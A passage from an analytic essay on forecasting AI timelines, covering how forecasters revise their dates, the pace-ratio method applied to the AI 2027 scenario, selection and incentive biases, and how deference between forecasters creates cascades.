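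People usually describe revisions by the median date, but the average of a forecaster's possible future medians doesn't have to equal her median today. Suppose she thinks present methods have a 60% chance of being enough. If they are, she expects AC in 2027 or 2028. If they aren't, she expects it between 2035 and 2044. She considers every date within each range equally likely, and next month she will learn whether present methods are enough.

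| | Today | If present methods are enough (60%) | If they aren't (40%) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AC by the end of 2030 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Median date | about September 2028 | start of 2028 | start of 2040 | about October 2032 |

Her probability follows the rule exactly. Her median will probably move eight months earlier, but the average of its possible future values is four years later than her current median. If she "corrected" her median to 2032 today, she would be giving a year in which she thinks AC can't arrive.

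The passage of time has a similar effect. In the earlier lognormal example, the forecaster thinks there is an 81% chance that two years will pass without the milestone. If that happens, her median moves later, and her probability of arrival within the original four years falls from 50% to 38%. In the other 19% of cases, that probability rises to 100%, so on average it stays at 50%.

A better way to look for foreseeable revisions is therefore to compare the probabilities that someone gave, at different times, for arrival by the same date. Comparing their past medians is a poor way to find them.

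### Later, then earlier again

Forecasters do not always revise toward earlier dates, as the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 show. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August, then to December 2030 in January 2026. FutureSearch, which had later dates all along, says the AI 2027 forecasters drifted toward its position during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" in early 2026.

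In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also moved his forecast later, for a reason that fits the rule well. He had thought unusually fast progress that year was quite plausible. When it didn't happen, he had to lower his probability of full research automation before 2028, just as he would have raised it if progress had been that fast.

Past revisions did not predict Kokotajlo's next move in either of two recent cases. The record up to April 2025 might have led someone to shift his median a year earlier, but he then moved it later for nine months. Those later revisions might have led someone to shift it later in January 2026, just before he began moving it earlier again. These forecasters read much of the same evidence and talk to one another, so their revisions amount to a small sample.

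The rule would also have worked poorly for Metaculus users. If they had kept moving their median four years earlier every year after 2023, it would have been 2025 by 2025. Their actual median in February 2026 was still 2033, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

Forecasters could have foreseen only part of what caused the reversal in early 2026. In the first quarter, new models stayed on the fast trend in time horizon, and Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Someone who had already expected the fast trend to continue shouldn't have changed their forecast because of this. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. Even if he had predicted the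 model's score, he might not have known how useful the model would be.

The November 2026 revision is harder to fit into the scheme. In Kokotajlo's August model, a speed-up as large as METR's had less than a 4% chance of happening by then. Even if he had decided beforehand that such a speed-up would raise his probability of SAR in 2027 to 80%, that possibility would have contributed only about three percentage points to his August forecast, so averaging over possible evidence more carefully wouldn't have helped him much. The 4% was probably too low, and to correct it he would have needed a reason to doubt the part of the model that produced it.

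### The pace ratio

A forecaster can correct for her own errors more precisely if she has written down what she expected to happen and when. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this with AI 2027. The method is to write a detailed, dated scenario, wait, and check whether events are following roughly the same path. If they are, the forecaster measures how fast, and speeds up or slows down the rest of the scenario to match. For a scenario published at time $S$ that puts a milestone $D$ months later, a pace ratio of $r$ gives

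$$\text{adjusted date} = S + \frac{D}{r}$$

This adjustment multiplies the time between the scenario's publication and the forecast date by $1/r$. Unlike a margin for caution, it can move the date earlier or later, and the forecaster doesn't choose its size by feel.

The adjusted date for AI 2027, counting from April 2025, depends slightly on the month chosen for the coding milestone. The table gives results for January 2027, when the scenario's main events begin, and for March 2027, which Lifland and Kokotajlo use for the superhuman coder.

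| Pace ratio | Source of the ratio | Coding automated, from January 2027 | Coding automated, from March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Kokotajlo's slower case, August 2026 | March 2028 | June 2028 |
| 65% | First grading, used again in April 2026 | December 2027 | March 2028 |
| 70% | Low end of the August 2026 range | October 2027 | end of December 2027 |
| 75% | Kokotajlo's main figure, August 2026 | August 2027 | October 2027 |
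| 90% | High end of the August 2026 range | March 2027 | May 2027 |

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project took 65% to mean AC in 2028, which matches the right-hand column. In August, it took 75% to mean mid-2027 and 60% to mean early 2028, which matches the January column. The two-month difference in starting point grows to about three months at these ratios, so comparisons of the published dates need to account for it.

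The formula also assumes that the measured pace will continue. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. When they put this into their model, the scenario's 2027 events began in mid-2028 instead of late 2027. Over the whole period from April 2025 to mid-2028, the ratio is about 55%, compared with the 65% they had measured.

The method also works only while events follow the scenario's path, because a percentage adjustment for speed can't correct for an event that isn't happening at all. The group thought that AI 2027's account of coding automation in early 2026 had held up very well. It was less happy with the part about mid-2026, in which the Chinese government brings the country's AI companies together into one effort. The group had seen no sign of that.

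### Which measures to average

Lifland and Kokotajlo could have reported several figures other than 65%. They grouped their predictions by subject and averaged the groups, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Weighting all fifteen predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule, and Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this subject deserved less weight than AI's abilities.

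Their choice is reasonable, but it can move the forecast by eleven months. Counting from January 2027, a ratio of 58% puts the coding milestone in April 2028, while a ratio of 84% puts it in May 2027. That difference is almost as long as the year that Kokotajlo added by hand in December 2025.

The individual measures varied even more than the averages. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion six months after publication, while the scenario has companies reaching that figure after two months. Progress on METR's time horizon was either 104% or 66% of the expected pace, depending on whether it is compared with the original graph, which contained an error, or with the trajectory the forecasters' model should have produced.

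Between February and August 2026, the group also changed which predictions it graded. It removed the predictions for benchmarks in mid-2025 and for computing power in late 2025, and it split its estimate of AI's effect on research into one for public models and one for internal ones. Part of the rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% may therefore come from these changes rather than faster progress. The largest miss in August was on public concern about AI. The group later agreed that it perhaps should have left this measure out, since public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would have raised the ratio and moved the dates earlier.

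### One ratio for every milestone

The most worrying result in the first grading was AI's speed-up of AI research, which the group estimated at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. Everything in AI 2027 after the automation of coding depends on this speed-up, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Even if benchmark scores, revenue and data centres had all grown at 80% of the scenario's pace, that would not have made those later events likely to happen on schedule.

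The AI Futures Project blamed the low score mostly on its starting estimate. When the group published AI 2027, METR hadn't yet released a study in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The group had therefore set the speed-up in early 2025 too high, and by late 2025 AI had only reached the level that the scenario begins with. The ratio for this measure therefore reflected both the pace of progress and a correction to an old estimate.

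In November 2026, nineteen months after AI 2027 was published, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the acceleration due to AI, previously far behind the scenario, was now five months ahead of it. The 24 months of progress in the scenario had taken 19 months, a pace ratio of about 126%. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 17%, because they were now measuring AI's effect on overall progress and relying on METR's new evidence. Applied to the coding milestone, a ratio of 126% would give a date in August or October 2026, but human engineers were still at work after both months had passed.

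The milestones therefore can't all be early or late by the same factor, and Lifland and Kokotajlo hadn't assumed they were. With slower growth in computing power, their 65% ratio implied a two-year takeoff. That matched Lifland's median, but Kokotajlo kept his at about one year. When Kokotajlo used the ratio again in August, he applied it only to the date of AC. The result was close to those from his other methods and moved his forecast by a month.

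## Correcting for who makes the forecast, and for the cost of being wrong

In 2021 Eli Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060. He later explained, in the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, that he had assumed people drawn to AI and AI safety are "biased toward / selected for short timelines". This reason for a late date was about the forecasters rather than computing power, data or algorithms, so someone who knew nothing about AI could have used it too.

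### Who becomes a forecaster

Someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to spend a career on it. So the people who work on it tend to be those who expected it early, some of them because of temperament rather than anything they knew. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, concludes that this selection probably makes experts' dates too early, perhaps by decades.

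A made-up example shows how selection could do this. Suppose that if everyone had the same information about AI, their dates would follow a bell curve with an average of 2050 and a standard deviation of 15 years. The quarter of people with the earliest dates go to work on artificial general intelligence. Their dates average 2031, and everyone else's average 2056. This 25-year gap is all bias from selection, because the first group's average is 19 years earlier than the overall average and the second group's is 6 years later. Most of the bias is in the smaller group, so a forecaster who relies on that group's dates needs to make a large correction.

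To estimate the real size, AI Impacts took from each prediction in a public collection the first year in which its author seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. The results for predictions made since 2000 are below, with medians from *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

| Who made the prediction | Number of predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
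| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups' forecasts as a rough upper limit on the bias. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. AI Impacts doesn't attribute either gap entirely to selection, because wishful thinking or the planning fallacy could also make people optimistic about their own field. This distinction hardly matters when correcting a date, since those are biases too. But AGI researchers may also give earlier dates because they know more, in which case the correction would be a mistake.

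The data are also sparse. The date of 2101 comes from six predictions, and the people in the table made theirs at different times over a span of at least twelve years, so some had seen much more progress than others. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers also varies, from about five years among the most optimistic members of each group to at least sixty among the least optimistic.

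Groups can differ by a decade for reasons that have little to do with who chose to work on AI. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest.

More recent evidence suggests that the differences between groups have become small. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups for the chance that AI would surpass humans at most mental and physical tasks by the end of 2030. The average answer was 14.0% among economists, 12.6% among superforecasters and 18.1% among the general public. The public gave the highest of these figures, even though most of its members haven't chosen a career in AI. The middle half of the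 public's answers ran from 5% to 25%, a much wider range than the gap between the groups' averages.

### Which dates people publish

Selection also happens when people decide whether to make a forecast public. Someone who expects AI within ten years is more worried, has a more surprising claim to make and will find a publisher more easily. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* compares public statements with surveys, where people give forecasts because they were asked. The surveys' median dates were later, by less than a decade at a very rough estimate.

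Part of that difference can come from the way people collect predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass for human in conversation (the Turing test) by 2029. The collection that AI Impacts used included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's, because "not by 2029" doesn't predict a date. Similarly, if ten people write books about the year 2050, the ones who expect AI before then will mention it, and the others may not.

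Historical collections of forecasts also draw heavily on a few groups of people. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, found that about 70% of the individual predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people one interviewer contacted in 2011 and 2012. The forecasters in this debate are still "a small world", as Mother Jones put it in November 2026.

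### Whether the correction worked

Applying both of AI Impacts' estimates in full to the AGI researchers' median of 2033 would have given a date in the 2050s or around 2060. That now looks much too late to Lifland, but his opinion isn't an independent test, because he has become one of the people whose forecasts he used to discount.

Results that anyone can check are better evidence. When Todd scored recent forecasts, he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had expected slightly faster progress than occurred. If the groups differed mainly because of selection, the outsiders should have been the most accurate. Their errors suggest that a good part of what looked like bias was knowledge, at least about the near future.

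A forecaster who accepts AI Impacts' estimate should double the expected wait rather than add two decades to a date today. Counting from 2015, AGI researchers expected to wait 18 years and other AI researchers 36. The same correction would add only one year to a wait of one year. AI Impacts also limits its argument to personal judgments, as opposed to explicit procedures that others can check for bias. The AI Futures Project's model is partly such a procedure, but the project guessed many of the inputs. A reader who worries about selection would do better to change those inputs than to add years to the result.

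### How the question is put

The medians mentioned at the start, 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, come from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey. For both, respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do the work better and more cheaply than humans, whether or not anyone adopted them.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. But researchers surveyed in 2016, 2022 and 2023 put the date for occupations more than sixty years later each time, and 104 years later in 2022.

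Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations produced dates 69 years apart. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about such a job may well give a later date for all jobs, but nobody has shown that this explains a gap that large.

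The way the question is asked also affects the answer. The researchers asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and the other half how likely the event was within 10, 20 or 40 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047, which is 24 years after the survey, combines the two. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, found a similar effect. It averaged the two sets of answers because earlier research gave no clear guidance on which was more accurate.

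No single adjustment corrects for how the question was asked. To reach the combined figure, a respondent who gave years would have to add 7 years to the wait, and one who gave probabilities would have to subtract 10. Neither change would necessarily make the forecast more accurate, because the combined figure is only a compromise between the two sets of answers. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations calls for a correction several times as large, and its direction depends on which question one trusts.

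The effects may also be weaker in people who have thought about the question for longer. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive, and the researchers expected the whole survey to take about 16 minutes. A forecaster who draws a full distribution has to answer both forms of the question. If her median is 2030, she can test herself by waiting a week and then asking how likely the milestone is by the middle of 2030. If she says 35%, her two answers conflict. Adding a year to both wouldn't resolve the conflict, so she has to work out which one she would bet on.

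### Reasons to name an early date, or a late one

An AI company's leaders have reasons to name early dates. A product that will soon transform the economy attracts investors and staff, and a government is more likely to act on a company's advice if the technology seems close. In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House recommendations for AI policy and said in its announcement that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

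Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined this prediction in late 2025 and put its chance of coming true at about 6%. He first had to work out what the company was predicting. The company wrote "we expect" in its announcement, which suggests more than 50%, but in its recommendations it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. Dario Amodei, in the essay that the announcement cited, wrote that they could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Greenblatt settled on 50% as a working assumption. Because the company's confidence was unclear, a reader who discounts the forecast for self-interest may be correcting a claim the company didn't quite make.

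Greenblatt also wanted predictions that people could check sooner. Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025, and Greenblatt judged that this prediction had failed. He knew of no others for early 2026, so he constructed a path to powerful AI in March 2027. On that path, AI makes research engineers almost 3 times as fast by June 2026 and 5 times as fast by September. His own median forecast was 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026.

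By August, Kokotajlo's middle estimate of the speed-up for software engineers was 2 times. That was more than Greenblatt had expected for December, but well below the path to March 2027. The average in Anthropic's staff survey was 4 times, roughly on that path. Anyone who discounts the company's date because of its interests therefore has to decide whether to discount its employees' answers too.

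Some announced dates are goals rather than forecasts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the company's March 2028 date for automated AI research an internal goal and said it might be quite wrong. Greenblatt couldn't tell to what extent it was also a prediction. A company can reasonably set a goal it has a 30% chance of meeting, so there may be no bias in such a date to correct for.

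A motive also doesn't show that a claim is false. If a chief executive would say 2027 whatever they privately believed, the statement carries no information, and a forecaster should leave her own date where it was, not move it later. Where leaders' statements do carry some information, the leaders' record is a better guide than their motives. Todd found that things they predicted would take six months took between one and three times as long. Applying the same range to Anthropic's prediction, counted as the two years from March 2025 to March 2027, gives a date between March 2027 and March 2031. But Todd's finding is about six-month predictions and might not hold for a two-year one.

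Other people have reasons to name late dates. An expert who wrongly predicts human-level AI within five years looks foolish, while one who says fifty years will probably never have to answer for it. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the field's early optimism had failed so badly. He also suggested that people with no idea of the date tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a sooner date seems unreasonable and a later one overconfident. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's coming progress in mathematics. According to Todd, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

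Nobody has measured how many years these pressures add to or subtract from forecasts. Different pressures affect different forecasters, and a forecaster who corrects only for the motives of people she disagrees with will become more confident in her original date.

### What caution means

Kokotajlo added a year to his forecast in December 2025 partly because he thought he should "err on the side of caution", which for him meant somewhat longer timelines. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* doesn't explain the remark much further. He linked it to Lifland's comments, so he may have meant that the model probably contained mistakes that made its dates too early, which is a claim about the model that people can debate. He may instead have meant that someone known for early dates should doubt himself. Self-doubt is a good reason to widen a forecast, which he also did, but it doesn't by itself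 justify a later median.

Caution could also mean avoiding a false alarm. If Kokotajlo names a year and nothing happens, people may ignore the next warning. That harm is real, but it comes from what he announces and how people interpret it, and doesn't affect when AI will arrive.

For someone responsible for safety, caution usually means being ready in case the danger comes early. The AI Futures Project took this view in January 2026, when it wrote that people should prepare for superintelligence because it might come soon, while stressing that nobody could confidently name the year. Kokotajlo's extra year made early arrival look less likely, so it would be wrong to read it as a safety margin, which would move the date earlier.

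### Planning for early arrival without changing the forecast

Suppose the forecast is the lognormal example used earlier, with a median of four years and a 19% chance of arrival within two. A government office can spend \$10 million now on an emergency plan. If the milestone arrives within two years and there is no plan, the office will suffer \$100 million of damage that the plan would have prevented. With $p$ as the chance of arrival within two years, the office should pay for the plan if

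$$p \times 100 > 10$$

that is, if $p$ is above 10%. At 19%, the expected damage without a plan is \$19 million, so the office should pay. It then spends its money on early arrival while believing that there is an 81% chance of nothing happening in those two years. It hasn't had to change its forecast to do this.

Suppose a foundation reads the same forecast while deciding whether to spend its whole endowment in the next two years. It has calculated that it should do so only if the chance of arrival in that time is above 30%. The table compares the honest forecast with two adjusted ones. In one, the forecaster has added a year to every date to avoid sounding alarmist. In the other, she has raised the chance to 40% because she wants people to prepare.

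| Reported chance within two years | Government office | Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (a year added) | Makes no plan: a mistake | Spends slowly |
| 19% (unadjusted) | Makes the plan | Spends slowly |
| 40% (raised as a warning) | Makes the plan | Spends everything: a mistake |

Only the unadjusted forecast leads both of them to the right decision. The forecaster can't fix this by choosing a better margin, because she doesn't know what each reader stands to lose. Readers who do know will already have allowed for it. If her unadjusted forecast were 6%, the plan would cost more than the damage it was expected to prevent. If she doubled that to 12% out of concern, the office would buy the plan anyway, because the damage would count twice, once in her forecast and once in the office's calculation.

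A planner who needs a single date can take one from the unadjusted distribution. Suppose each year of being ready too early costs $a$, and each year of being ready too late costs $b$. The planner's expected cost is lowest if she is ready at the time $r$ for which

$$F(r) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If being a year late is as bad as being a year early, $r$ is the median. If it is nine times as bad, $r$ is the 10th percentile, which in Lifland's December 2025 forecast for AC was mid-2027, five years before his median. If being early is nine times as bad, as it might be for an investor who loses heavily by moving too soon, $r$ is the 90th percentile, which was 2085. Both planners are being cautious, and they can choose these different dates while accepting every probability in Lifland's forecast.

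Few real plans depend on one date. In November 2026 thezvi argued that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when superintelligence doesn't arrive that year. His argument that people should be ready didn't require him to raise his own probability for 2027 above 50%.

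## Moving toward other forecasters

A forecaster can also change her date because an equally informed forecaster expects a different one. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's three forecasters shared a model and most of their evidence, but their dates for AC in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were quite different.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
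| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, but their medians span 26 months and their 90th percentiles span forty years. Each forecaster knew what the other two believed and could have moved their dates toward the others'.

### Independent impressions and deference

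A forecaster's independent impression is what she would believe from her own reasoning, before giving any weight to what others have concluded. Deference means moving away from that impression because of their conclusions. If someone shows her a bug in her model and she fixes it, she isn't deferring, because the argument would have convinced her whoever made it. Lifland and his co-authors made this distinction in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, their reply to the physicist who had examined their code. They thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes, but they disagreed with most of the critique and didn't accept that the model was bad.

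One reason to defer to another forecaster is that people can't put everything they know into an argument. An engineer who has spent years training models may have a sense of what will be hard that she can't fully explain, and her date reflects some of that knowledge even when her stated reasons are weak. Averaging two forecasters' dates also reduces the typical error by about 30% compared with either date alone, if the forecasters are equally good and their errors are independent. A forecaster who refuses to move therefore needs some reason to think she is better informed than the other forecaster, who can often give the same reason.

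Kokotajlo deferred in this way in August 2026, when he used a doubling time of 5 months for coding uplift instead of the 3.5 months that Anthropic's staff surveys implied. He was moving toward his colleagues Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who felt that the doubling was slower but hadn't found an error in the survey figures.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project gave much less weight to the opinions of some researchers at AI companies who expected AI research to be automated sooner than the group did. The group respected these researchers, who kept repeating their prediction in public and in private, but said this counted only a little because many other researchers expected later dates. It argued that if nobody at the companies had thought AC possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so some of them expecting it had to be evidence in its favour.

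The argument is correct, but a made-up example shows why the effect is small. Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 40% chance of arriving by 2029. She is 99% sure that some company researchers would predict this if it were true, and 90% sure that some would predict it even if it were false, because the companies employ a lot of enthusiasts. Hearing the prediction raises her estimate to about 42%, whereas hearing no such prediction from anyone would have lowered it to about 6%. One of the group's authors agreed with a reader who suggested that the group's forecasts had a "low but non-zero" sensitivity to opinions inside the companies.

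### When two forecasters meet halfway

Suppose Anna's median is 4 years away and Ben's is 12, and both decide to adjust.

| What both of them do | Anna | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 12 years | 8 years |
| Add a year | 5 years | 13 years | 8 years |
| Stretch by 1.25 | 5 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| Move halfway to each other | 8 years | 8 years | None |

If Anna and Ben each add a year to their forecasts, they remain as far apart as before. If they stretch their timelines because they have become more cautious about their models, Ben moves by three years and Anna by one, so they disagree more. If each moves halfway toward the other, they agree, though neither has learned anything about AI.

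The compromise can also lose much of the probability that Anna gave to an early arrival. If both forecasts are lognormals with the same $\tau$ of 0.8 as the earlier example, Anna gives the milestone a 19% chance of arriving within two years and Ben gives it 1%. If they average their medians to get 8 years and keep the same $\tau$, the chance in their joint forecast is only 4%. Averaging their probabilities instead, as in a mixture, would make it 10%.

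A third person, Carla, then reads that two careful forecasters both say 8 years, and she'll probably take this as confirmation. Their compromise makes her too confident because it hides the eight-year gap between their original forecasts of 4 and 12, which was the best sign she could have had of how uncertain the question is. It doesn't make her date wrong, since she could have averaged 4 and 12 and reached 8 herself.

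If only Ben moves, Carla gets the date wrong as well. She sees 4 and 8, and averages them to 6. Anna's impression has three-quarters of the weight in that average, a half directly and a quarter through Ben. Anyone who averages Kokotajlo's August forecast with Lifland's has the same problem, because Kokotajlo's already includes some of Lifland's opinion. Adding Greenblatt as a third forecaster would make it worse, because Kokotajlo also used Greenblatt's opinion on the doubling time, and relied on a private estimate of Greenblatt's when judging how much AI was already helping.

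### How a cascade forms

Opinions can pass through many people in this way. For example, four forecasters might publish one after another. The first thinks the milestone is 30 years away. The other three would each say 10 years on their own reasoning, but each publishes a figure halfway between that and the average of the forecasts already published. They publish 20, 17.5 and about 16 years. The four published forecasts average 21 years, while the four independent impressions average 15. Because she published first, the first forecaster's opinion makes up 55% of the published average.

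Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that many people could name a median AI timeline but few had done the work to form an independent impression. If people treated each other's dates as independent, they would all be updating on the knowledge of perhaps ten people and would hold their dates too firmly. A community that kept hearing the same dates could also conclude that it had more or less settled the question. Clarke also worried that the people who talked to each other most would drift to similar dates for no good reason.

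A standard formula shows how little repetition is worth. If $n$ forecasters are equally good and the correlation between any two of their errors is $\rho$, their average is as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8, ten forecasters are worth 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 1.25. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for AI forecasters, but there are reasons to think it is high. Naam points out that several famous charts of approaching superintelligence use the same METR data on time horizons. The forecasters also comment on each other's drafts. The acknowledgements in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* include Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland, although the post argues that a very early date is unlikely.

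One person's methods can be correlated too. In August 2026 Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because he was struck that extrapolating time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for AC. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the dates, which makes their agreement better evidence. But he made all the guesses himself, and all three methods used the same model of how fast AI's abilities grow. An error in that model would move the three dates together, so a slight increase in confidence seems about right.

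Margins for error can build up in the same way as opinions. In December 2025 Kokotajlo started from a model date of 2029 for AC and published 2030. A reader who knows that models of this kind have contained bugs might add a year and get 2031, but Kokotajlo's date already allowed for those bugs, so she has allowed for them twice. A colleague who adopts her date and adds another year for the same reason would get 2032.

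### Did deference make forecasts too late?

In an online exchange some years ago, Kokotajlo argued that cascades, in which people copy one another's forecasts, had pushed forecasts later. The other participant feared that cascades had pushed them earlier. This participant had noticed that Kokotajlo treated timelines of more than 20 years as "long", although the median in Cotra's report was longer than that and the medians in surveys of researchers were longer still. The participant saw almost no solid public defence of the early dates and suspected that people were copying them.

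Kokotajlo replied that without cascades, people in their community would on average expect AI sooner. He gave two pieces of evidence and called both weak. When he polled readers of one of his posts, their "inside views" were notably earlier than their all-things-considered views. He also thought people who expected AI within 15 years often kept quiet, or were evasive about their arguments, because they considered the arguments dangerous to spread. He added that the wider public thought early dates crazier than late ones. AI Impacts, by contrast, had concluded that people with early dates were more likely to publish.

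The poll shows that deference moved its respondents' average date later. If everyone in a group moves the same fraction of the way toward the group's own average, the average stays the same, so the respondents must have given extra weight to someone with late dates, such as Cotra, the surveyed academics, or people they only imagined to be typical. This is equally consistent with a cascade from a few prominent forecasts and with sensible respect for people who had studied the question more. Progress since then has mostly favoured the earlier dates, so deference probably made the respondents' forecasts worse, but they could not have known that when they answered.

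It is hard to find out whom people defer to by asking them. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey from October 2022 in which 91 users of two web forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong, named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The most common answer was themselves, but one respondent commented that they thought they might have claimed an "inside view" when they really had some intuitions, a distrust of other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. They felt that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's numbers had influenced them heavily, even though they would not have given those forecasts so much weight if they had been reading them for the first time.

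### Publishing both numbers

Clarke recommends that people say whom they are deferring to and how. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives some examples. One person might say that she thought for half an hour, put her own numbers into Cotra's framework and got a median of 2030, but doesn't know whether she accepts the framework's assumptions. Another might say that he uses Cotra's dates because she seems to have thought about timelines the most. A third might admit to having no view and not knowing whom to trust.

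People who do have a view can do the equivalent by publishing their independent impression next to their all-things-considered forecast. Anna would write, "My own reasoning gives 4 years. Giving Ben half the weight makes it 8. I haven't allowed for mistakes in my model." Carla can then average Anna's 4 and Ben's 12, see the eight-year gap between them, and add a margin for mistakes, knowing that Anna hasn't.

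One commenter on *Broad Timelines* already does a version of this. To avoid starting cascades, they usually state probabilities close to what they would believe without deference, and they describe the effect of deference separately. Deference makes their distribution somewhat wider and its median later, and also raises the chance of very early arrival. They admit they can't completely separate their own view from deference, because that view came from talking to many people.

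Forecasters also have something firmer to compare if they write down their own dates before reading other people's. Another forecaster, who had not done this, first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's when he read the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update. When he looked at his numbers more carefully, he found he was close to Lifland on both AC and TED-AI, and he remarked that his views weren't very stable.

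### Averaging, standing apart and widening

Forecasters who still disagree after exchanging arguments can move to the average of their dates. This is the best choice if they are about equally skilled and their errors are independent, but those conditions are hard to meet. The average also depends on which forecasters are included, so adding one more who expects AI in 2060 moves everyone's date.

Forecasters who disagree can also keep their own dates and publish the difference, as the AI 2027 team did. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, said in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, that other team members expected later dates than Kokotajlo. The scenario needed specific dates, and the team used Kokotajlo's. Lifland later explained that giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee, though he thought pushing for dates between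 their views would probably have been reasonable. A set of forecasts can include everyone's dates, so it doesn't require choosing between them.

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that forecasters should respond to lasting disagreement among experts by widening their distributions. To hold a narrow distribution, a forecaster has to think it very unlikely that some of her equally capable peers see the matter more clearly than she does, when this happens about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence. Many of them have broad distributions themselves. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

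He suggests that it would be reasonable to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, whose medians for the automation of remote work were 4, 13 and 40 years away. Suppose all three forecasts were lognormals with a $\tau$ of 1. Cotra's would have an 80% interval from 3.6 to 47 years. The mixture has almost the same median as hers, but its interval runs from about 2 to about 76 years. So someone who already agreed with Cotra would keep her date but become much less sure of it. Kokotajlo and Erdil would have to move their medians a long way, which is harder to persuade people to do when they think they know why the others are wrong.

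Ord also thinks that some of the disagreement is only apparent. One person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Both statements are true on Ord's distribution. People who disagree in this way only need to show each other their full distributions, and neither has to defer to the other.

Ord's readers raised several objections. The commenter who keeps deference separate agreed that forecasts should be wide but disagreed about how to act on them. They gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five, but argued that most people should work on early scenarios because these are more dangerous and easier to plan for, as the world will have changed less. They also thought work aimed at early arrival would be fairly useful if AI came late, more so than work aimed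 at late arrival would be if AI came early.

Another reader complained that Ord's examples of transformative AI, such as AI able to take over from humanity or a doubling of the pace of technological progress, could arrive at quite different times, and that people might argue for years about whether any of them had happened. Ord agreed that the examples were vague, but answered that even with a precise milestone, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, one would still have to forecast how it relates to the changes that matter. Still, the complaint has some force against mixing forecasts. If two people mean different things by "transformative AI", a mixture of their dates is wide partly because of the wording, and evidence about AI won't reduce that part of the spread.

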